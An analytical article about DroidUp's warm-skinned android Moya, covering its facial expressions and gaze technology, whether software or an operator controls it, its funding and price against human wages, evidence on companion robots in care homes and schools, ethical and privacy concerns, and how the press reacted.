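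The evidence for that use is poor. In 2008 the psychologists Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke examined 697 expressions frame by frame, from people who were showing, faking or hiding emotions. Microexpressions appeared in 2% of the expressions and in about a fifth of the participants, and never across the whole face. Most liars will therefore not show one. A microexpression also doesn't show why somebody is hiding a feeling, and a nervous traveller may have the same reasons as a smuggler.

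Some psychologists doubt that expressions reveal inner emotions in any simple way. Sato and colleagues mention Alan Fridlund's view that a facial expression is a social message to whoever is watching, which would make a smile more like an invitation than a measure of emotion.

OODA Loop reports DroidUp's claim that Moya can replicate human microexpressions. The launch coverage uses the word more loosely. eWeek's *China Reveals World’s First ‘Biomimetic AI Robot’* applies it to subtle facial movements, then lists nodding and posture, which aren't facial expressions, among the small cues on show. New Atlas credits the camera and AI with enabling Moya to make microexpressions. A camera can help the software choose when to move the face, but the motors could make the same movements with the camera off.

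Moya could probably produce something as brief as a microexpression, since Nikola's actuators can complete an expression in a quarter of a second. But a twitch at the corner of its mouth would be an imitation, because an engineer, or software an engineer trained, would have chosen it, and it would not reveal a hidden feeling. Fridlund's theory suits androids better, because small movements can work as messages with or without an emotion behind them. A slight lift of the brows while a patient is talking could usefully signal that the microphone is picking up speech, but it would mislead the patient if it suggested sympathy.

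### From camera to smile

Before Moya can return a visitor's smile, its camera must take a picture, and its software must find the face, estimate the expression, choose a response and convert that into motor commands. The motors must then start and stretch the skin. DroidUp has published no timings, so the values below are reasonable estimates for a robot of this kind.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Capture and deliver an image | 30–50 ms |
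| Find the face and estimate its expression | 20–50 ms |
| Choose a response by a fixed rule | under 10 ms |
| Choose a response with a large language model | 500 ms or more |
| Start visible movement of the skin | 50–100 ms |

With a fixed rule, the face starts to move 100 to 200 ms after the camera captures a recognisable smile. But smiles take time to form. If one becomes recognisable to the software only after 250 ms, the face responds roughly 350 to 450 ms after the person began to smile.

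*Human-robot facial coexpression*, the Columbia engineers' 2024 paper on Emo, argues that such delays make mimicry look disingenuous. The engineers trained a second model on videos of people's faces to spot the tiny changes that come before a smile. It could predict a smile about 839 ms in advance, early enough for Emo to smile at the same time as the person. Chaona Chen, a researcher at the University of Glasgow, told Science News that many people who meet a social robot for the first time are disappointed by how limited it is.

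People also take time to mimic an expression. Hsu, Kelbakh and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry*, filmed 26 adults as they watched Nikola smile and frown. The adults copied its lip and jaw movements after about 200 ms, and its smile and frown from about 400 ms. A robot that used a fixed rule could roughly match these delays without predicting anything. A robot that predicts expressions can also guess wrong and smile at someone who wasn't about to smile.

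Delay does more damage during speech, because a mouth slightly out of step with the voice looks dubbed. When Hu and colleagues shifted the lips by a single video frame, a thirtieth of a second, the error became about four times as large. A half-second shift made it more than 20 times as large. People also start to shape their lips 80 to 300 ms before the sound, so software that waits for the audio moves the lips too late. The usual solution is to prepare the whole phrase first, then start the voice and lips together.

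That preparation adds to the pause before an answer. Kang, Alitai and colleagues (2026) say in *Fluid-Xpress* that language model delays cause unnatural silences in social robots. Designers can cover a silence by having a fast process make the robot nod or glance aside, as if thinking, while a slower one composes the reply. Methods that draw a digital face, locate points on it and then calculate motor commands add further delay at each stage, according to *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026).

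An expressive face also makes a robot's mistakes more damaging. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, a study of brain activity, that errors make people more suspicious of a humanoid, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner. If Moya smiles warmly while a patient describes a bereavement, the patient may trust it less than a tablet that showed no expression.

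### Cameras behind the eyes

New Atlas says Moya's camera is behind its eyes, but Stuff says it is between them. The camera's position affects how the robot aims its gaze. Nikola and Emo have cameras inside their eyeballs, so the software can point an eye at a visitor by turning it until the visitor's face is in the middle of the picture. With a camera between the eyes, the software has to make a small geometric correction that depends on the visitor's distance.

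Moving the eyes convincingly takes more than one motor. If a robot's eyes are 6 cm apart and a visitor is 60 cm away, each eye has to turn about 3° inwards to meet the visitor's gaze. Nikola's eyes can do this because each turns sideways independently. Eyes that stayed parallel would seem to look past the visitor, though at 3 m hardly anyone would notice.

People usually start a larger turn with their eyes. The head follows, and the eyes rotate back by the same amount to keep the gaze on its target. A robot can copy this if its software tracks exactly how far the neck has turned. When the neck lags behind its command, the gaze slides off the visitor's face and has to jump back.

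A drawback of cameras in moving eyes is motion blur. If an eye turns at 300° per second, a moderate speed for a human glance, and the camera's shutter is open for a hundredth of a second, the picture smears by 3°. A face a metre away spans only about 8.5°, so the blur is about a third as wide as the face, and software may fail to find the face. A 20° glance lasts only about 70 ms at that speed, so the robot can discard two or three frames and start looking again. Human brains do something similar, suppressing much of what the eyes take in during fast movements. A fixed camera between the eyes would avoid this blur, but its picture would still blur when the head turns.

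The robot can do all of this without understanding anyone. Face detection gives the position of a face in an image, which is enough to point a motorised eye at it. Recognising a smile takes a further program, and working out why the person is smiling takes much more. Identifying the person is also a separate step, with consequences for privacy. A visitor can't tell from Moya's steady gaze which of these programs is running.

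### Eye contact with a machine

Simply aiming a robot's gaze at people can still affect them. In *Making eye contact with a robot*, Kiilavuori, Sariola and colleagues (2021) had participants face either a person or NAO, the small toy-like robot. The person or robot looked either straight at them or away. The researchers measured skin sweat, which increases with arousal, activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, and the brief slowing of the heart when something catches someone's attention. With both the robot and the person, direct gaze increased arousal and smiling-muscle activity and slowed the heart more than averted gaze did.

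The robot's effect was weaker on some measures, and *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction* describes the influence as similar to a human's "though to a lesser extent". Jari Hietanen, who directed the project, told Tampere University that people know the robot is a lifeless machine but "treat it instinctively as if it could see us". Babies may react in much the same way, according to later work from the same laboratory covered in PsyPost's *Robots eye contact elicits human like responses in infants*.

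Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues (2023), in *Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot*, tested whether people respond differently to a robot's gaze when the robot seems to act on purpose. Participants' smiling muscles responded more to direct than to averted gaze whether or not the robot seemed intentional. One later brain response, associated with more deliberate attention, differed between direct and averted gaze only when the robot seemed intentional. For DroidUp, this suggests that direct gaze can be enough to produce an initial reaction, but a lasting sense of contact depends on how the robot behaves.

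NAO has no skin or eyelids. Its eyes don't move, so it looks at people by turning its head. The basic effect therefore doesn't require realistic eyes like Moya's, but these experiments can't show whether such eyes would strengthen the effect or make people uneasy.

A more engaging face could also have drawbacks. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *When Humans Play in Competition With a Humanoid Robot*, players of a competitive game took longer to decide when iCub, a child-sized research robot with movable eyes, met their gaze. A customer choosing a savings account might not want the bank's robot to stare. Hu and colleagues also warn that robots with more engaging faces could exploit people's trust, especially that of children and the elderly.

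Researchers can produce effects like these with very simple software. In *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing*, Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues used a program that located a participant's eyes so that the iCub robot could look into them before glancing to one side. In their first experiment, people's attention followed the glance only if the robot had made eye contact first. A robot museum guide could use this to direct a visitor towards an exhibit.

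### Who or what was in control?

DroidUp has not named the AI model Moya uses for conversation, or said whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server. Citing promotional videos, eWeek describes a multimodal AI system that processes speech, expressions and context in real time and can hold long conversations. RobotToday's *Silicon-Based Girl Evolves* says that Moya expressed emotions and conversed at the Zhangjiang conference, but gives no example of a question or answer.

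The claim is plausible. For a week in May 2025, visitors to the World Exposition in Osaka described situations to Nikola, whose software inferred a suitable emotion and performed it. *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* lists the system's parts, including programs that track people, locate sounds, and recognise and produce speech. A well-funded startup could assemble something similar in 2026, and today's language models would improve the conversation. But DroidUp may not have used such a system in its showroom, because much simpler methods could produce nearly everything in the videos.

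| What a visitor sees | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| A smile, nod or wink | A recorded sequence |
| Eyes that follow the visitor | Face detection, or an operator watching the camera image |
| A smile in return | Expression recognition and a fixed rule, or an operator pressing a button |
| A sensible answer to an unexpected question | Conversational software, or an operator speaking through the robot |

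A company could also mix these, with automatic gaze, recorded gestures and a person handling awkward questions. DroidUp has not said which it used, either at the launch or in June.

Timing could help show whether an operator is controlling Moya's eyes. A visitor could step suddenly to one side while somebody films both faces, then count the frames until Moya's eyes begin to follow. A person takes about 200 ms just to react to something unexpected, so a lag that was always under 150 ms, or about five frames of ordinary video, would rule out an operator. A longer lag could come from either an operator or software. Testing the conversation would be harder, because a slow answer could come from a language model or from somebody typing.

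Visitors' reactions don't show whether Moya's expressions are preprogrammed. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, people smiled back at the robot Nikola even though each of its smiles was a fixed sequence of motor commands.

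## DroidUp's plans for selling Moya

DroidUp wants to sell Moya to businesses and institutions, although some of the publicity has presented it as a robot girlfriend. The company was raising money and collecting orders before outsiders could check whether software or a hidden operator runs the robot. Buyers need to know which, because they would have to pay an operator's wage on top of the robot's price.

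### Money, orders and a production target

On 4 February 2026, days after the unveiling, DroidUp announced it had raised nearly 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. Gasgoo's *DroidUp Secures Nearly 100 Million Yuan Financing* names two lead investors, the Shanghai Pudong Leading Area Investment Center and Shanghai Zhangjiang Sci-Tech Venture Capital. A fund from Henan province also took part. DroidUp has its headquarters in Zhangjiang, in Pudong, and its production subsidiary in Henan. Regional funds often invest to attract industry to their area, so their money is weaker evidence of demand for Moya than an investment from a chain of care homes would be. Two industrial companies also invested. One belongs to the Xiamen Solex group. The other is Qingdao Zhenghe, apparently the Chinese name of Choho, which was already a DroidUp partner.

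Sources disagree about what to call this round. Gasgoo calls it "Pre-A+", while StartupIntros, a database of startup funding, lists it as a Series A and the company's only funding. According to zhangxinyue, DroidUp had already completed a Series A of 100 million yuan in 2024. A Pre-A round normally comes before a Series A, so at least one of these labels is wrong. DroidUp has raised about 100 million yuan if there was only one round, or about 200 million if there were two.

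Neither sum would pay for much manufacturing. In September 2025 Li Qingdu expected to build several hundred robots that year and 2,000 to 5,000 in 2026. If each robot cost 50,000 yuan to make, which would be cheap, the first 2,000 would use up the whole February round. DroidUp would need customer deposits, loans or another investor.

The target is ambitious but not absurd. ChinaTechNews' *Unitree's Record IPO and China's Humanoid Robotics Industry* (2026) reports that Unitree, the largest seller of humanoids, sold over 5,500 in 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the Shanghai company AgiBot reached 15,000 in June 2026. The top of DroidUp's range would nearly match Unitree's 2025 sales, while the year before DroidUp hoped to make a few hundred robots. Li gave the figure when discussing Walker 3, four months before the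 company unveiled Moya, so it doesn't show how many Moyas DroidUp means to build.

DroidUp also said in February that it had more than 1,000 intended orders, which are non-binding statements of interest from customers. The figure covers all of the company's products, including the bare Walker 3 as well as Moya. Most of the orders are probably for cheaper machines, because 1,000 Moyas at the reported price would be worth 1.2 billion yuan, while Morgan Stanley put all of China's humanoid orders in 2025 at just over 2 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

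In July, *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots* (Hu, 2026), an interview for the business news service Yicai, reported that the company had received "more than a thousand orders", without the earlier qualifier "intended". Customers may have signed contracts in the meantime, but since the number is the same as five months earlier, it seems more likely that the qualifier was lost in the interview or the translation.

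### From patrols to "emotional value"

DroidUp's description of its market changed considerably in less than a year.

| Date | Markets the company named |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Guided tours, inspections, industrial sites and healthcare, for Walker 3 |
| December 2025 | Tourism performances, security patrols, research and education |
| February 2026 | Companionship, entertainment characters and elderly care, as uses for the new money |
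| July 2026 | High-end reception, healthcare companionship, education and entertainment characters, for Moya |

In September 2025, Li wanted to start with guiding and patrolling, and move on to harder work only after doing both reliably. At the December conference, he told International Services Shanghai that DroidUp would concentrate on business customers until 2027. Its partners then included the retailer JD.com, Huawei's AI chip business and Anbang Save-Guard. Two months later, the funding announcement put "emotional value" first. The phrase covers companionship and "IP activation", which in Chinese business jargon means bringing a brand's character or mascot to life.

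DroidUp's plans changed less than they appear to in the table. Healthcare was on the list from the start, and guiding remains in the form of reception work. But a patrol robot has a definite job, and its owner can count the intruders it missed. Whether people enjoy a companion robot's company is much harder to measure, so a customer would find it harder to dispute the robot's success.

Li gave Hu a more practical reason in July. He said large language models had made it relatively easy to deploy a robot for companionship, compared with one that does household chores. Industrial customers, by contrast, want to know what return they will get on their investment. Li is right that robots have improved faster at conversation than at housework, but care homes may be just as interested in their return as factories are.

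### A robot at drama school

DroidUp had put a human face on a walking robot before Moya. It worked with the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology to develop Xueba 01, a male android whose name is slang for a straight-A student. Zhang, in *China's first robot accepted into drama and film studies PhD programme*, quotes its creators calling it a "handsome male adult". The Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted it as a doctoral student at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in summer 2025. Wang (2025), in *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program*, says the purpose was to explore how generative AI and theatre might combine.

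Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) describes the robot as an improved Walker 2, 1.75 m tall, with a face capable of over 100 expressions. Its four-year programme is in digital performance design, and its supervisors include Li and Yang Qingqing, a professor at the academy. Xueba 01 could already "sing" pieces from three kinds of Chinese opera, but Li conceded that its movements lacked "smoothness and aesthetic appeal". His team was using motion capture to record professional performers so that the robot could learn from their gestures and expressions.

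Calling this a doctorate is publicity. The recordings are more useful, because they are the kind of training data Li values most. A theatre school is a sensible place to collect them, and some could presumably improve Moya's gestures too. Xinhua gives Xueba 01's weight as 32 kg, the same figure usually quoted for Moya, although Xueba 01 is 10 cm taller and has an older skeleton. The two robots may weigh the same, or one robot's figure may have been reused for the other.

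### What 1.2 million yuan buys

eWeek traces Moya's starting price of about 1.2 million yuan to a South China Morning Post video. A face made to order might well cost more.

In September 2025 Li said that around 150,000 yuan was a reasonable price for a humanoid robot. Moya costs eight times that. Li added that robots are like cars, with expensive, specialised models as well as ordinary ones, and an android with heated skin is specialised. However, he then discussed elderly care, greeting and guiding, which are the jobs he now wants Moya to do, and repeated the figure of 150,000 yuan.

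A rough annual cost helps to show what the price means for a customer. Suppose that Moya lasts five years, has no resale value and needs upkeep worth 10% of its price each year. The cost per year is then

1,200,000 / 5 + 0.10 × 1,200,000 = 360,000 yuan

DroidUp has not published Moya's service life or maintenance charge, so the figures assumed for both are guesses. The total also leaves out electricity and interest. The wages below are the averages for service staff at larger firms in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*.

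| Option | Cost per year (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Moya | 360,000 |
| Moya with a full-time operator on an eastern wage | 447,000 |
| A robot at Li's "reasonable" 150,000 yuan, same assumptions | 45,000 |
| Service worker, national average | 79,857 |
| Service worker, eastern China, including Shanghai | 87,308 |

Moya would cost about four times as much as a receptionist in Shanghai. That comparison slightly understates the robot's value, because employers also pay social insurance on top of wages and a robot can work at weekends. If insurance adds 30% and the robot works a 56-hour week instead of a 40-hour one, it replaces about 159,000 yuan of labour a year. Moya still costs more than twice as much, even assuming that it does everything a receptionist does, needs no one to look after it and has a battery that lasts the day. Without the adjustments for insurance and hours, its price would have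 to fall to about 290,000 yuan to match the cost of one worker in eastern China.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025) lists a basic humanoid that can wave, walk and shake hands for rent at about 3,000 yuan a day. Renting one for 120 days would cost as much as Moya does in a year, so a shopping mall that wants a robot only for the New Year holiday would spend less by renting.

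Buying Moya makes sense only if the robot attracts extra visitors. A museum that charges 50 yuan for a ticket would need 7,200 extra visits a year for five years, or about 20 a day, to cover the cost. That is quite plausible in the first year, because walking androids are still rare, but much less plausible by the fifth.

### The precedent of Pepper

SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, tried to sell a sociable robot called Pepper to many of the same customers a decade earlier. Pepper is 1.2 m tall and clearly looks like a machine, with a white plastic body, wheels instead of legs and a tablet on its chest. It went on sale in Japan in 2015 for 198,000 yen, about $1,600 at the time, plus monthly fees that totaled several times the purchase price over three years. Shops, banks and care homes tried it. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had stopped production the year before, after making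 about 27,000.

Moya's sellers start from a worse position than Pepper's in some ways, because Pepper was far cheaper, even with the fees, and had a very large company behind it. Li himself warned that a buyer might one day find that a robot's maker no longer existed. Aldebaran, the French company that designed Pepper, became insolvent in 2025.

Pepper, which predates modern language models, relied on scripts and rather poor speech recognition. A modern model would make it a much better talker and remove one of the main complaints about it. But people can also talk to the same model through a phone or a cheap speaker. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people aged 75 and over reported significantly less loneliness after using an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. DroidUp therefore has to show what a body adds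 to the conversation, and what a human-looking body adds beyond that.

### Hospitals and care homes

DroidUp describes Moya's role in healthcare as companionship. In practice, Moya would greet patients, chat, answer questions and perhaps hold a hand, but it would not lift or wash anyone. Zuowei Technology, a company in Shenzhen, has designed two humanoids specifically for elderly care, and the Longhua District Government shows one doing a simple physical task, handing an older person a bottle of water.

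The best trial for comparison used Pepper. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) recruited residents from eight care homes in England and one in Japan. They randomly assigned each resident to ordinary care or to one of two versions of the robot, one of which had more detailed information about the resident's culture. Residents with a robot could use it for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, to talk, play games, listen to music or call relatives.

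Thirty-three residents completed the trial. Emotional wellbeing improved in those who had either robot compared with those who had none (p = 0.031). Loneliness fell slightly, but not significantly, and physical health did not change. The result is encouraging but tentative, because the questionnaire scores eight aspects of health. If these were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The ordinary care group also had no new visitor, so the trial can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the attention that came with it.

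For safety, the researchers kept Pepper in one place and let it only swivel, so any benefit it had didn't come from walking. They also thought its artificial appearance helped by keeping it out of the uncanny valley, but they didn't compare it with a human-looking robot like Moya.

Other evidence is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a review in which 28 of 33 studies reported benefits, but most of the studies used small robots, especially the PARO seal, and many had weak methods. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a scoping review, found that better mood was the most commonly reported benefit, but it also found neutral and inconclusive results.

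The case for warm skin is strongest in care homes, but a home would have to weigh Moya's cost against that of staff. Service workers in health and social services earn 68,143 yuan a year, according to official wage statistics, so Moya's annual cost would pay for about four of them, even with insurance included. If 50 residents shared one Moya, its six-hour battery would allow each of them about seven minutes a day.

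### Schools and universities

DroidUp's plans for education are vague. Moya might teach a language, explain an exhibit or serve as a machine for students to program. Corporate and academic laboratories already buy humanoids for research, as Fortune notes, and may become the company's most dependable customers. But a laboratory studying walking would do better with a bare Walker 3, which is easier to repair because it has no skin to remove first.

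The general evidence for using social robots in teaching is fairly good. Tony Belpaeme and colleagues concluded in a 2018 review that the robots had achieved results similar to human tutoring on restricted tasks, largely because of their physical presence. In a larger experiment the following year, Paul Vogt and colleagues gave 194 Dutch children, aged about five or six, a series of English vocabulary lessons using either a tablet alone or a tablet and the small robot NAO. The children learned words, but those with the robot did no better than the others.

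Neither result gives a school a reason to want a robot with humanlike skin. A realistic face would be more useful in medical training, where students could practise telling a patient bad news or recognising pain. The android head Nikola can already produce a recognisable expression of pain. DroidUp has not proposed this use for Moya, though it is one of the few jobs in which it matters that a robot looks human.

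### Banks, museums and shopping malls

Customer service is one of DroidUp's four target markets. According to TechRadar, the company wants robots like Moya to answer questions and give directions in stations, banks, museums and malls.

In 2018 Heriot-Watt University placed a Pepper robot in an Edinburgh supermarket for a television programme, and the shop withdrew it after about a week. Background noise confused the robot, and it told customers looking for beer to try the alcohol section. It also attracted far fewer people to a table of free samples than a human assistant did. This trial of one robot in one shop, with pre-2020 software, gives little evidence of how well a good language model would answer. Two problems remain, though: shops are still noisy, and a customer with a question about beer usually wants to be shown the shelf.

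The Henn na Hotel in Japan opened in 2015 with a human-looking robot among its receptionists. By early 2019, it had removed more than half of its 243 robots of various kinds. Some of them had created work for the staff, who had to step in for jobs such as copying passports.

A humanlike face may still attract attention, which is useful at an exhibition or a mall entrance. It could equally put people off, as research on the uncanny valley suggests, and heated skin would add little in this market.

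### People who live alone

There is real demand for company. UBTech, a rival manufacturer, cites more than 90 million adults living alone in China and 118 million older people whose children have left home, according to AAP's *UBTECH Launches UWORLD U1*. UBTech has a commercial interest in these figures, and people who live alone are not necessarily lonely. But *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) puts loneliness in long-term care at up to 42%, even though people there live among others.

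*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes several recent trials of companion robots:

| Robot and participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI care robot, 60 older adults living alone | Two months, half without the robot | Less loneliness, isolation and depression |
| LOVOT, a small huggable robot, 15 single older adults | Repeated sessions, no control group | Less loneliness over time |
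| Hyodol, a care robot in the form of a doll | Analysis of different kinds of user | Some reductions, not statistically significant |

The first of these is the most persuasive because it had a comparison group. Its participants said the robot restored their daily routine and kept them company. People can also keep using such machines after the novelty wears off. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, participants who lived alone were still using a conversation robot after several weeks.

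Very little of this evidence concerns robots shaped like adults, let alone androids. The systematic review that covered the Amazon Echo found three studies of pet robots and only one of humanoids, which was a case study. An'an, a rival robot that looks like a panda cub, responds to touch and speech and is meant for nursing homes and special education, according to Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *'Cyber panda' to offer emotional support* (2026). People won't expect a panda to understand a bereavement, as they might expect a humanlike robot to.

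A human body could matter more in long relationships than in short trials. Someone might find it easier to confide in a robot with a human face than in a toy, and might find a warm hand comforting at night. No one has tested this with a robot like Moya. Households are unlikely to buy one at the present price, and one of Fortune's interviewees sees "a long way to go" before people are comfortable with humanoids caring for the elderly at home.

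### Would people come to depend on it?

The argument for companion robots is that if a nursing home is short of staff and a resident's family rarely visits, the resident may otherwise have no company. Participants in *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* argued roughly this. They thought Pepper would be of little use to a couple living at home but valuable to residents with few visitors. They also suggested that it could bring a group together as a curiosity.

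Caregivers in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, however, worried that older people would go out less because the machine was enough for them. One spoke of "a relationship at the push of a button". A robot is always available and doesn't get bored or need anything, so other people may start to seem like hard work.

Research does not settle the matter. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites some studies which found that robots could reduce family visits, and others which found that companion robots eased loneliness. The effect probably depends a good deal on the robot's design. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, used a small robot that passes on conversations with relatives and human operators, so part of what it provided was human contact.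 If Moya regularly suggested that a user call their daughter, it would be less of a substitute for her. But a company that earns money from the time people spend with its robot has a reason not to design it that way.

People who depend on a robot can also suffer when they lose it. Papadopoulos and colleagues set aside time to support residents who might be sad to lose Pepper after just two weeks. In late 2024 Embodied, the American maker of the children's companion robot Moxie, ran out of money and told parents the robots would stop working. A resident who had lived with Moya for years could lose it in the same way, so a care home should ask what happens to the software if DroidUp fails.

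Li acknowledged these worries, telling Hu that adult companionship looked commercially promising but carried many risks and controversies in China, and that the ethical problems could become quite complicated. Selling to institutions helps by putting a professional between the robot and the lonely person, but the problem remains because care home residents are often lonelier than shop customers.

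### Is a warm, smiling robot a lie?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that a robot pet can do its owner much good only if the owner is deluded about what it is. On this view, the comfort is worth little because it rests on a mistake, and selling it is wrong. The argument seems stronger against Moya than against a robot dog, because Moya's face, skin and gaze imitate signs of a person who is paying attention and cares.

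One reply is that comfort doesn't require a false belief. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died, and participants in the eye-contact experiments reacted to NAO's gaze even though they knew it was a machine. An adult who enjoys Moya's company while knowing that it is a machine isn't deceived.

That works for people who can keep the fact in mind. Someone with dementia may forget it and wait up for the robot as if it were a human visitor. The CARESSES trial is little help here, because the researchers admitted only residents with adequate cognitive ability. A defender could argue that a calming illusion is kinder than distress, which is why carers sometimes go along with a resident's false belief. But a carer can judge when to stop, while a company that builds the illusion into every unit makes that decision in advance, without having met the residents.

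KrASIA's *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* reports that UBTech plans to donate androids to older people living alone and to families who have lost an only child, and that the company says it can recreate a chosen person's face and voice. DroidUp has announced nothing similar, but Moya's interchangeable appearance would make such recreations possible in principle.

The risk would be smaller if Moya looked more like a machine, like the grey-faced Ameca. It would also help if Moya regularly reminded people in conversation that it is a robot. But both measures work against the "highly bionic" appearance that DroidUp is charging 1.2 million yuan for.

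### Cameras in the bedroom

Moya has to watch patients to make eye contact with them. This would add little surveillance in a bank, which already has ceiling cameras. In a care home, however, Moya could record people undressing, confused or in pain, as well as room-mates and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. Some of those recordings may leave the building if DroidUp runs the conversation on a remote server or lets an operator take over.

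In one study in the loneliness review, older adults in London and outpatients in Osaka who considered a companion robot raised concerns about privacy, control of their data, slow replies and the loss of human contact. In the CARESSES trial, researchers nearby watched and listened to every session for safety, with the residents' knowledge. That was reasonable for two weeks under an ethics committee, but a commercial robot would be there for years.

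The usual argument for cameras is that they also protect people, since a robot that can see might notice a fall. Nurses also see residents undressed, but they don't keep a recording. UBTech says its androids process data locally where possible and let users view, export and delete it, according to KrASIA. Those promises are sensible, but a resident with dementia would need help to use these controls, and DroidUp has made no comparable public commitment for Moya.

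Closing Moya's eyelids could partly protect people's privacy. If its only cameras are inside its eyes, the eyelids would cover the lenses, and everyone in the room could see that they were covered. This wouldn't stop a microphone from recording, and it wouldn't work if the camera sits between the eyes, as Stuff reported, or if the Walker 3 platform's lidar and extra cameras are still running under the clothes.

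## How the public and the press reacted

Few of the people who have commented publicly on Moya have met it. Most had probably watched one of the two launch videos, each under two minutes long, or a shorter clip. The newsletter that reprinted New Atlas's article lists a 28-second clip on Facebook with the tagline "Science fiction coming to life".

### Chinese social media

Early reports described Chinese social media users as divided. According to tech360.tv, some were fascinated by Moya while others were uncomfortable with its movements. The French site Aruco described a similar mix of admiration and unease. But foreign coverage included very few comments from Chinese users.

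The best-known comment is a threat to throw Moya off a balcony if it came near the writer's bed. Tom's Guide attributes it to a Chinese internet user, while TechRadar attributes it to someone commenting on the South China Morning Post's video. The wording differs slightly between the two articles, perhaps because two people translated the same Chinese sentence. If so, the comment may come from a Chinese platform and appear in the video. TechRadar also quotes someone who thought Moya's ghostly walk would deter burglars. If that joke came from YouTube, it is poor evidence of opinion in mainland China, where the government blocks the site.

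By May, Daily Galaxy was reporting that reactions on Chinese social media had split "almost evenly between fascination and unease", but it gives no count and names no platform. Its article is unreliable on other points too. It says air-driven artificial muscles move Moya's limbs, whereas the promotional article published in June describes motors and cords. It also says DroidUp has not confirmed the use of Walker 3, although the company's product director had discussed it on camera.

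### Creepy, impressive or just badly made?

The English-language press mostly described Moya in the same few words. SlashGear and TechRadar both put "creepy" in their headlines, and New Atlas reported that most of the reactions it had seen were "obvious" remarks about the uncanny valley. Others compared Moya to a walking ghost, or to the androids in *Westworld*, a film and later a television series about a theme park populated by robots. The *Westworld* comparison is partly a compliment, since those robots look just like people.

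Writers disagreed about what was wrong with Moya. Asia Business Daily blamed the unease on the robot looking too human in its headline. TechRadar's writer thought Moya was still easy to recognise as a robot because of its "plasticky skin, dead eyes, and slightly jerky movements". BGR's *This New Chinese Robot Brings The Uncanny Valley To Your Home* argues that viewers don't know why a realistic robot frightens them.

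New Atlas readers left nine comments under its article on Moya, three of them about the robot's eyes. One diagnosed a "fierce right convergent Strabismus", a squint in which the right eye turns inwards. Another mentioned crossed eyes and pasty skin, and a third joked that Moya could hold eye contact with two people at once. None of the nine comments included the term "uncanny valley". The squint could be a calibration fault in one eye, or the normal inward turn of eyes aimed at someone closer than the camera. Either would be much easier to fix than a face that people dislike for reasons they can't explain.

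The other six comments had little in common. One reader noted that the price would pay three teachers for a year and asked about maintenance, one expected the AI to be forgetful, and one thought the industry had a long way to go. One was in love with the robot, one found it "Not that odd", and one seemed to hint at sexual use.

The press often mocked Moya's walk, but the jokes were less independent than they look. In March, Griffin (2026) reused New Atlas's line about walking in heels almost word for word in *This new warm bodied humanoid robot has people in China all excited*, but changed the walker to a man wearing women's heels for the first time. Kurt Knutsson wrote in his Fox News column that Moya walks like someone recovering from leg day at the gym, which closely resembles TechRadar's joke about a hard workout. He also listed plasticky skin, vacant eyes and imperfect movement, in the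 same order as TechRadar. The stiffness is real, since other writers noticed it too, but these four jokes probably represent two people's impressions.

Praise usually came with a reservation. Stuff noticed that the gait wasn't quite right but was impressed by how good it was. The warmest praise was for the eye contact. Financial News wrote that reporters at the launch said it almost gave them a sense of human connection. Their reaction deserves extra weight because they saw the robot in person, although the article does not name them.

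A few viewers may have doubted that Moya was real. Robotic Gizmos' *Moya Biomimetic Humanoid Robot Debuts* opens with its writer admitting to first thinking the footage came from Veo 3 or Sora, two programs that generate video from written descriptions. The writer then accepted that the robot existed. This one example doesn't show how common the suspicion was.

Knutsson made the most serious case against the robot. He argued that warmth removes one of the few clear signals that separate machines from humans, and that creepy reactions "are not irrational" but early warnings about surveillance, consent and emotional manipulation. Manipulation is a particular concern with an android because a human face invites trust, but surveillance is not, since a metal robot with the same cameras would record just as much. Financial News presented his column as evidence that experts were increasingly concerned,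 but he is a technology journalist and the only person it quoted on the point.

### Where the "robot girlfriend" came from

Some of the press suspected from the start that Moya was for sex. Tangermann wrote in early February that the warm skin could make it harder for DroidUp to deny an adult purpose. Stuff mentioned that it had covered "a couple of AI sex robots" before, and New Atlas expected people to sexualise Moya whatever DroidUp intended.

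On 9 February, Glaze described Moya in a headline as "built for human companionship", although the article added that DroidUp hoped to sell it to healthcare companies. The earliest known use of the phrase "robot girlfriend" came three days later in Fan (2026), *Robot girlfriends are a reality as Chinese company creates $173,000 AI companion*, on the car and lifestyle site Supercar Blondie. According to Fan, DroidUp said it had built Moya for companionship, conversation and emotional interaction. "Robot girlfriends" was the site's own wording.

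On 13 April, eWeek said a "separate marketing narrative" from DroidUp described a customisable Moya as an AI "robot girlfriend". eWeek did not name or quote the document, and no such text from DroidUp has been found.

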